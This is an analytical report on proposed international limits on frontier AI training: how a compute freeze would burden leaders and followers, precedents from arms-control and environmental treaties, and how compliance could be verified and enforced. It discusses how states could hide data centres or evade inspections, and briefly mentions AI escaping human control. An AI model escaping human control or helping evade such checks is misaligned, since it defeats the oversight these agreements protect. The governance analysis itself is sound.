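Even if every party obeyed MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, they would give up different things. American companies would have to cancel the largest planned runs, and the United States would lose whatever lead those models might have brought. China would lose its chance to overtake the United States, but it would also stop falling further behind. A country that had never planned a large run would lose almost nothing.

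The value of a freeze to China depends on whether the gap would otherwise grow or shrink. In the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast interview *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire argues that export controls get more punishing over time because staying six months behind costs more as training runs grow. He notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba both complain of having too little computing power. If he is right, China would otherwise fall further behind, so freezing the gap at about seven months would be a good deal for it. If Chinese developers were about to catch up, they would give up much more by accepting a freeze.

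Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing favours AI arms control partly because slowing everyone down helps whoever is behind. The Chinese strategists whom McGuire describes believe almost the opposite, that great powers use arms control to protect their advantages. Both complaints can apply to the same ban, which would deny the leader progress it was counting on and leave the follower in second place.

A freeze would also shift the competition from building models to using them. McGuire's interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, suggests that how fast a country deploys AI may matter more than a lead of a few months. McGuire largely agrees about short leads, though he thinks nothing could make up for a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months. He also says the United States would be behind if China had equally good models and deployed them faster. An American president who shared that worry would see the same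 limit on both countries as a loss for the United States, even if the seven-month gap didn't change.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines when governments should lift such limits, also assumes a seven-month gap and warns that incentives to sign may be sensitive to it. It predicts that governments that see large benefits in AI will care more about having an accurate test of when it is safe to resume. The leader would probably care most, because it would have paused the most advanced work.

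### Models that already exist

The ban applies to new training, so its burden on each party depends heavily on the models that party already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could legally train either model from scratch again, but their owners and users could keep running them. xAI could also keep Grok 4, which may have used five hundred times the permitted training compute.

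A single compute limit would preserve the ranking on the day the agreement took effect, much as the nuclear treaty's 1967 cut-off did. MIRI's draft sets the same training limits for every party, but a party that already owned a very large model would keep it, while others could no longer build one. If training methods improved threefold a year, a developer working at the limit would need more than five and a half years to match a run the size of Grok 4's. The draft also restricts the research that produces those improvements, so the wait could last as long as the agreement.

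Developers would therefore have a strong reason to complete the largest runs they could afford during public negotiations, before the ban began. The nuclear treaty avoided this problem because its cut-off date was eighteen months before the signing, so by then no state could rush through a test to qualify. An AI agreement could likewise exempt only models finished before the talks opened, although companies would then have to shelve models they had already paid for.

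Open-weight models make the freeze less unequal. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models whose weights are already public. A country that had never trained a large model would start with one at least four times the size of anything it could legally build, and could adapt it within the limit on further training. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so the lasting gap in models might be modest.

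An important new capability can still emerge within four months. Dodge and Hochberg cite Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders instead of releasing it. The models that companies hold back are often the ones a rival government would most fear, and that government might never be allowed to train an equivalent under a freeze. Developers could also stop publishing weights before the agreement began, which would leave followers with older models.

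### Secret methods and large chip holdings

A leader may also know how to get a better model from the same amount of compute. If its methods are eight months ahead of a follower's and methods triple in efficiency each year, the follower would need about twice as much compute to match a model the leader trained at the limit. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the follower would need almost five times as much. A limit set only in FLOP would not reduce this advantage.

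MIRI's draft would reduce the leader's advantage. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so OpenAI would have to disclose a secret technique before using it in a large run. China might then learn the technique through the technical body without France learning it. The provision would therefore help the second-placed country catch up with the first more than it would help other countries.

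Chips give a leader a larger and more visible advantage. If two countries run the same downloaded model and each copy needs eight chips, a country with 16 million chips could run two million copies, while a country with one million could run 125,000. The first country could serve more customers, search more software for weaknesses and give each copy more time to work on hard problems. It could also resume large training runs sooner if the agreement collapsed.

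Most countries have far fewer chips than China. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on the use of AI, describes a "Compute North" of rich countries that have legal authority over advanced chips and a "Compute South" that has to rent computing power from them. Free model weights do little for a country in the second group if its supplier can raise the price or end the lease. This dependence matters more under a training ban, because countries would then compete mainly on how much AI they could run.

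### Ways to divide a limit

The choice of rule matters a lot when limiting chips. Suppose a leader has 16 million H100-equivalents and a follower has one million, the ratio 80,000 Hours estimates for the United States and China.

| Rule | Leader may hold | Follower may hold | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical ceiling of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | The follower; the leader gives up 94% |
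| Ratio of 5 to 3, with the follower keeping what it has | 1.7 million | 1 million | The follower; the leader gives up 90% |
| Both cut by half | 8 million | 500,000 | The leader, which stays 16 times ahead |
| Leader freezes now; follower doubles each year until level | 16 million | 16 million after four years | The follower |

The same cap on chips for every country would remove nearly all of the leader's advantage, while the same cap on new training runs would mostly preserve it. A government that proposed "equal limits" without saying what it wanted to limit could mean either.

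Leaders have their own fairness argument against identical ceilings. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances for the computing that companies use to run models. It argues that OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, would have to cut people off if it received the same allowance as a small company. The paper instead proposes basing allowances partly on energy efficiency. Applied to countries, that would probably favour the United States again, because Nvidia's chips do more work per watt than Huawei's.

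The five-to-three ratio in the naval treaty of 1922 was easier to accept because Japan's fleet was already a large fraction of America's. In AI, the same ratio would require the leader to scrap almost as much as full equality would. Washington would accept a ten-to-one ratio more readily, but China would have to agree in writing that it was a tenth as important as the United States. Equal percentage cuts would avoid a written ranking and shrink the absolute gap, from 15 million chips to 7.5 million in the example. But the leader has plenty of chips to cut, while Chinese developers already say they don't have enough.

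A later start would let followers continue for a time after the leader stopped. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch a leader that has paused, so a grace period of that length would erase the American lead. It would also bring another developer to the most dangerous level, which a non-proliferation agreement is supposed to prevent. The agreement could, however, cap the models a follower trains during the grace period at the capability of the best open-weight ones. The follower would gain experience and a model of its own, and the model itself would add little danger because anyone can already download an equivalent.

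States could also pool their development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a project in which participating countries would jointly buy a world-leading cluster and train a model on it. Followers would gain access to a cluster and model that few could afford alone. According to the paper, the project would need security strong enough to withstand espionage by other states. That is easiest if the weights stay in one place, but a participant with only remote access would depend on the host and might want its own copy. The paper also considers countries outside the project, which share the risk from AI and so have a fair claim to some of the benefits. But it notes that many international agreements look more like deals among those who have something to offer.

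*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would go further and give lagging states a veto. In the simplest version, AI chips would need operating licences, and each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding them. The veto is meant to be used rarely but to give lagging states enough leverage to make leaders slow down or share technology. This arrangement is the most favourable to followers, so a leader would be very reluctant to accept it.

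Compensation favours the leader, which pays to keep its advantage. One version uses tradable permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the "Plan A" scenario by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries cap their total production of computing power and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder, and pay the proceeds to their citizens. It notes that ownership of the machines would stay concentrated even though the income was shared. If countries traded permits with one another, a poor country could sell its allowance for a steady income, but would end up without the computing power.

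### Destroying what exists: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, doesn't let any party keep an existing stockpile. Every party with chemical weapons had to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous stocks within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. A party could ask for up to five more years. The percentages were the same for everyone, so Russia and the United States had to destroy far more than India.

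Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent, more than 90 percent of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017. The United States missed the final 2012 deadline but finished in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks. Scher and colleagues also report that parties declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018. But the leaders carried out the main obligation, though slowly and at great expense.

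In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States keep 2 percent of its chemical weapons stockpile until every country capable of making such weapons had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many developing countries objected that this would divide the world into haves and have-nots, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had. Bush dropped the proposal in May 1991, and negotiators finished the text the following year. This is closer than anything in the nuclear record to a case of followers holding out for an equal limit and getting it.

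India's behaviour also supports the reciprocity claim. It rejected the nuclear treaty as unequal but ratified the chemical one in 1996. India had previously denied having any chemical weapons, but it then declared about a thousand tonnes of mustard agent and had destroyed it all by 2009. Egypt has stayed out of the chemical treaty, mainly because Israel has nuclear weapons, so equal terms inside one treaty may not satisfy a state worried about an inequality outside it.

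The leaders gave up much less than they would in AI. Chemical weapons are of limited use against well-equipped troops, both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile in 1985. India, too, had far less use for mustard agent than for nuclear weapons.

Applied to AI, the same approach would require every party to delete its models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That would remove the advantage of having trained early, but it would work badly because open models have already been widely copied. Law-abiding companies would have to delete their best systems, while anyone who kept a copy of DeepSeek-R1 could still run it. Whoever had secretly kept the best model would then have the advantage. Ending public access to good existing models would also make the agreement unpopular from the start. Freezing the current ranking is less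 fair, but it seems the better choice unless the existing models are themselves dangerous.

### Paying for a later start: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of these chemicals at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, well below the American level, could delay each step by ten years and increase their use in the meantime, as long as they stayed under 0.3 kilograms.

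Parties also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol. Later, they also stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products containing CFCs from them. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, probably to protect that trade.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, although it bound the rich countries and gave developing ones a long delay. Both wanted money and technology to switch to substitutes. In 1990 the parties met in London, agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

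Developing countries also hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund, and decisions need a majority of both developing and developed countries. The amended text says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the promised finance and technology. A developing country that doesn't receive enough help can notify the other parties, who decide what to do before anyone treats it as a violator. The nuclear treaty gives non-nuclear states no comparable recourse if the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

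Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040.

China and India held out even after the rich countries accepted binding limits, until those countries also offered compensation. Both would have faced trade restrictions if they had still refused. This doesn't show that compensation alone would have worked, because the rich countries never offered it without limits on themselves. Followers in an AI agreement might likewise insist that the leader accept a limit first, then bargain over what else they should get.

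Two differences make the Montreal Protocol hard to copy for AI. Chemical companies such as DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and the US government's own analysis found that Americans would benefit even if the United States acted alone. OpenAI has no obvious substitute to sell in place of a more capable model. The protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to use CFCs, which did gradual, limited damage, while a follower that used its grace period to train a dangerous model might cause a disaster at once.

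### Ceilings only for followers: the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited other countries' chips but not America's. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier included the United States and eighteen close partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and companies could ship chips to them almost freely. The third included China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, for which Washington would refuse licences by default.

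Most countries were in the middle tier. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, explains that Washington would presume approval for licences to this group, but the rule capped the chips each country could import. Through 2027, the cap was a total processing performance of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 each. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls, and approved data centre companies could bring in more under separate limits.

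For comparison, xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single American data centre in 2024. The ceiling was the same for middle-tier countries of very different sizes. Malta could have had about one H100 for every eleven people, and India about one for every 29,000. Companies that used the more generous route for trusted operators also had to keep most of their computing power in the first tier, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

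Seventeen of the European Union's twenty-seven members were in the middle tier, and the European Commission objected that the rule split its single market. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped it under President Trump in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

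Nobody asked the middle-tier countries to agree to these ceilings, so the rule is a poor test of what followers will accept. But it shows that limits aimed only at followers also harm the leader. Nvidia would have lost sales, and the United States would have strained ties with countries whose help it wants against China. Opposition from American companies and the next administration ended the policy before any follower had to comply.

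Accounts of the rule's legal status differ, largely because they date from different months. Dodge and Hochberg wrote in July 2026 that Commerce had rescinded it in 2025. But two months earlier, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, had found that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had only told its staff not to enforce it. Even the department's press release existed in two versions, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. McGuire was therefore right to call the rule "still technically on the books" when he spoke.

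That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally removed most of it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the worldwide licensing requirement, the controls on model weights and several exemptions among the deleted parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule keeps an exemption for chip manufacturing and Washington's claim to control certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. The country ceilings are therefore gone, but Washington still has much of the legal reach it would need to impose new ones.

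The replacement still treats countries differently. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. They also need one to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

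## Can the leaders' promises be checked and enforced?

A follower gets little from a limit on the leader if it can't tell whether the leader is complying. Nuclear agreements are a poor precedent because the most intrusive inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons.

Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must open all its nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors only by choice. President Johnson offered to admit them to American sites in December 1967, after West Germany and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and spare American ones. His offer excluded any site with direct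 national security significance, so the inspections give non-nuclear-weapon states such as Mexico and Sweden no information about American warheads. The IAEA visits only a handful of the plants on offer, since a few missing kilograms of plutonium matter little in a country that can legally build bombs.

The United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles and warheads under separate treaties. New START allowed each side eighteen visits a year, and together they made 328 before the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. No other country took part in the inspections or could demand that they resume.

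The Chemical Weapons Convention treats its parties more equally. International inspectors watched the United States destroy its last chemical munitions, so a leader will sometimes let outsiders into its military sites, though in this case the United States no longer wanted the weapons.

### Checking a compute limit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is an early survey of how governments could check compliance with an AI agreement. According to MIRI's summary, governments would need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Some of the necessary methods already exist.

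| Task | Methods that exist | Methods in development |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity data, informants | Ways to find small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Track new chips | Factory inspections, serial numbers, shipping records | Chips that report their location and resist tampering |
| Inspect data centres | Visits, cameras, seals | Monitoring that can withstand a determined cheat |
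| Tell training from the running of finished models | Power measurements, slower cables, switching chips off | Secure records kept by the chips, large-scale reruns of declared work |
| Check on research | Interviews, employment records, whistleblower schemes | Ways to detect a small team that needs few chips |

Finding existing chips is probably the weakest step. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can get before outsiders can no longer find it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

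Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence for a precise size cut-off, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But these results assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Using 8-bit numbers, a site with 10,000 could finish a training run at MIRI's proposed limit in little more than a day.

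Ownership records narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. MIRI's draft requires governments to declare any group of more than sixteen H100s, which is hundreds of times smaller than anything a satellite can reliably find. Other countries would depend on the host government to search honestly for small sites.

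New chips are easier to follow because so few companies make the parts. Inspectors could start at the factories that produce processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow each chip through packaging and testing to a declared data centre. The draft would require owners to give fourteen days' notice before moving chips, and governments to update their registers every ninety days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the processors, could not easily sign as a state, but it already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

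Governments could begin physically inspecting data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous coverage. The paper also describes a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. The top level, which aims to catch active deception, combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample hardware. The researchers who devised the scale consider that level not yet feasible.

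MIRI's draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and relies more on automated checks there. Scher and colleagues admit that parties might see this as unfair. The provision resembles the exception in Johnson's offer, and the leaders would have the most sites that qualify for it.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors inside a data centre have to work out what the chips are doing. Chips that are training a model together normally exchange far more data than chips running a finished one, so inspectors could require slow connections between groups of chips. This would leave enough capacity to answer customers' questions but make large training runs impractical. The restriction becomes less reliable as developers find ways to train with less communication. Some training also looks very similar to ordinary use, because the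 model spends much of its time generating answers that it then learns from.

A second method is to rerun part of the work. The operator keeps a record of each job and saves copies of the model as the job runs. Inspectors choose a few stretches at random, repeat them on chips they trust, and compare the results. This can expose a false description of a job, but not a job the operator left out of the records. To find omitted jobs, inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were working.

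Ideally, the chips would keep tamper-proof records. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready in months. They hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where those chips were.

Until then, if inspectors can't establish that chips comply with the rules, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and largely for that reason they expect control of declared sites to work. This makes technical sense, but politically it requires an American president to let a foreign inspector's doubts close a data centre that serves millions of customers.

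Verification methods don't each have to be perfect if a cheat would need to defeat several of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the hardware, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics.

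People may be the best source of information about forbidden research, because it can take place without many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to keep track of many of them. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence could also frighten the researcher into silence. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when many scientists refused to speak without an official witness.

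The draft also offers whistleblowers asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to report violations. An American engineer who disclosed a secret military project would still risk prosecution at home unless Congress changed the law.

### Would followers have inspectors of their own?

Followers would have some part in checking compliance with MIRI's agreement. Any party could help monitor the first count of chips, and each would send a representative to the division that classifies research. A follower could also request a short-notice inspection and would have to approve the inspectors. The host would have 24 hours to let them in, and no country would have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

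But the United States and China could each veto the request. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, though under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within twelve hours to stop it. That rule gives a small state much more power in principle, although no state has ever requested such an inspection.

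The technical body would have no duty to share what it learned with anyone but the United States and China, so France would have to rely largely on what the two rivals chose to reveal about each other. Those disclosures would be of some use because each country would have good reason to expose the other's cheating, but they would be much less useful if both were cheating or if one kept quiet in exchange for a favour.

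In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't one, while other American government scientists thought it was. The panel's conclusion spared the Carter administration a confrontation with Israel or South Africa, the main suspects. Other countries had little data to check it against.

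Followers have tried to get inspectors into the leaders' territory. In 1986, Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union welcomed the offer, but the United States wanted to keep testing. A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site that summer, by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The comprehensive test ban later gave every signatory access to data from a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The network operates even though the treaty isn't in force, and it has detected all six North Korean tests.

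An AI agreement could share its data in the same way. Followers could do some checking without permission, because anyone can buy satellite images and read American building permits. South Korea and Taiwan could compare the memory and processors their companies sell with the chips that the United States declares. These methods would work less well on China, which publishes less and is building its own supply chain. None of them would reveal what the chips were computing.

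### What inspectors would learn

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, says an ideal scheme would show that a party is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. MIRI's draft is far from that ideal, because the technical body could review the code and data for a large training run and also ask for copies of the model, including the finished version.

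The draft is also inconsistent about who could use those copies. Parties would have no right to models that others had trained, but the technical body would have to give Washington and Beijing all the information it received, unfiltered. An American company might reasonably fear that its model would end up in China. Followers might fear that both superpowers would learn from their work without teaching them anything in return.

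More inspectors would make a leader's promise easier to believe, but each one might take home methods that the agreement was supposed to contain. Nuclear negotiators face the same problem with warheads. A nuclear-weapon state that showed its designs to other countries' inspectors could be helping those countries build a bomb, which the NPT forbids.

From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on a solution to this problem. Their experts built a detector that could examine a sealed container and show the inspector only a green light if the contents matched what the owner had declared, or a red light if they didn't. The project is the closest nuclear precedent for letting a follower check a leader, but it was only an exercise, and no treaty uses the device.

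An AI version might report only that a training run had stayed below the limit. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. Followers would still need to trust the tools, so they would want to help build them or at least be able to take apart randomly chosen units. These tools matter more to followers than to the two leaders, who could probably accept some exposure to each other but have little reason to give France or India the same access.

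### Leaving the agreement

Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it needs nobody's approval.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The next year, the United States agreed to arrange two new reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on plutonium production. That deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003, North Korea announced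 that it was leaving the NPT with one day's notice, on the grounds that it had already served the rest of the required three months in 1993.

The Security Council imposed no sanctions at the time. It acted in 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear device. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that defies a non-proliferation agreement, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. North Korea had used its years in the treaty to build up nuclear expertise, and it kept its plants and plutonium when it left.

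MIRI's draft tries to close this gap. A departing state must give twelve months' notice. During that time it has to destroy its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or transfer them to a site the Executive Council approves. After it leaves, other states can still use force to stop it from building superintelligence.

These terms would be harsh but enforceable against a state with a few thousand imported chips. The United States, however, would have to give up the world's largest stock of AI chips for exercising a legal right, and a government that had decided to race would have little reason to cooperate. It could also finish a very large training run in a few weeks, so a year's notice would protect others only if its chips were already off or closely supervised.

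Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or require licences from several countries to keep chips running. They could also move important hardware to third countries, which could seize it if the owner left the agreement. This option resembles the collateral that Patell and Guest suggest. It would give some followers a sanction of their own, if they could stop the owner from taking the hardware back.

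### Who could punish Washington or Beijing?

Enforcement under MIRI's draft begins with a complaint. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the Executive Council can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

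The council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any finding against itself. Both also have a veto in the Security Council. However, any party with credible evidence may take protective action without waiting for the council. France, for example, would have the same legal right as China to sabotage an American data centre. In practice, only the other superpower could attempt this without risking ruin, and even its safety would depend on the accused state keeping its promise not to retaliate.

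States have used force to stop nuclear programmes only in countries without nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. When the United States concluded that Russia had broken the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, it complained for years and then left the treaty in 2019.

Majority voting would at least let followers penalise a leader politically. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the executive council of the chemical weapons organisation, for the first time in the organisation's history. Losing a seat is a mild penalty, but MIRI's draft has no equivalent because its council members are not elected.

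Some followers could also withhold supplies. In its 2025 trade dispute with Washington, China limited exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and this helped produce a truce. Dutch or South Korean restrictions could hurt American chip production, but they would not stop a training run on chips the United States already had.

### The threat to start racing again

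A follower's most direct answer to cheating is to stop restraining itself. Under international law, a serious breach of a treaty can similarly entitle an affected party to suspend it. Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing relies entirely on this threat. MIRI similarly argues that if one state rushes to build superintelligence, others that have their own hardware and doubt they can stop that state may abandon the agreement and join the race.

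This deters the leader only if it fears a race with the follower. Gan's payoffs illustrate this, although the numbers are arbitrary. A country gets 2.5 if both sides pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If discovery has probability *p* and always leads to a race, cheating yields an average of 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*, which is worse than obeying once *p* exceeds about 32 percent.

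If the leader were so far ahead that it would get 2.0 from a race instead of 1.0, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 58 percent to deter it. If the leader valued a race at 2.5 or more, even certain discovery would not be enough.

A wide gap also makes the follower less likely to carry out its threat. In the earlier invented example, a follower with less than a 3.6 percent chance of winning did better by staying out of the race even if the leader had accepted no limit, and the leader could work this out too. Late detection can widen the gap. A follower that starts seven months behind and discovers the cheating after six months may by then be thirteen months behind. It may also need time to rehire researchers and replace worn-out chips.

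China could enforce a limit on the United States much better than France could, because China is close enough in AI to race and has other ways to hurt the United States. A follower that expected to fall further behind would need a sanction that did not depend on its own AI, such as control over some of the leader's chips.

### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the leaders' promises can be checked and enforced. She considers perfect verification impossible and proposes instead to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side does better by complying. In Gan's terms, a one-in-three chance of discovery could be enough if the punishment were severe.

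She also thinks Washington and Beijing could make a much more modest agreement than a permanent speed limit. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a sharp increase in dangerous biological or cyber abilities or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If development approached a dangerous level too fast for safeguards to keep up, specified work would slow or pause. Neither government would have to share the other's values, since both would lose if AI escaped human control.

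This is a sensible way to reduce how much the two sides have to negotiate, but some of her warning signs would be hard to check. A rival might notice an unusual increase in chip use, but it couldn't easily tell how much of the research at a company was being done by the company's AI. The company itself might be reluctant to measure this honestly if a high number would force it to stop. Wagman recognises that independent evaluators inside companies, which Amodei has proposed, would not by themselves settle suspicions between countries.

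Her argument is also mainly about two powers that can hurt each other. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The body's record shows how such pressure works on a leader. Members review one another's laws, and the body publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks treat those countries with more caution. In 2016 its reviewers criticised the United States for failing to record who really owned American companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from this requirement, and the United States has never appeared on the lists.

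## What do governments offer and demand now?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to cap its own AI development. They were bargaining over chips, accident warnings and the role of humans in military decisions, while most other governments asked for technology and a say in the rules.

### The American position

The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead in AI and has shown little interest in trading any of it away. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said American developers had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins"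 (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI of every kind.

Trump accepts some rules. He said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". His position is compatible with domestic safety tests and a narrow agreement with Beijing, but it leaves hardly any room for an international body that could stop an American training run. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 fits this position. No other government signed it, so none has standing to complain if a company ignores it.

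The United States offers its partners technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips to finished applications, so that other countries would build on American systems. In December 2025 Japan, South Korea, Britain and several others joined the United States in Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, and India joined in February 2026. Partners can hope for investment and a favoured place in that supply chain, but the United States accepts no limit on what its own companies build.

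Washington's chip policy towards China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Trump has suggested that the US might allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

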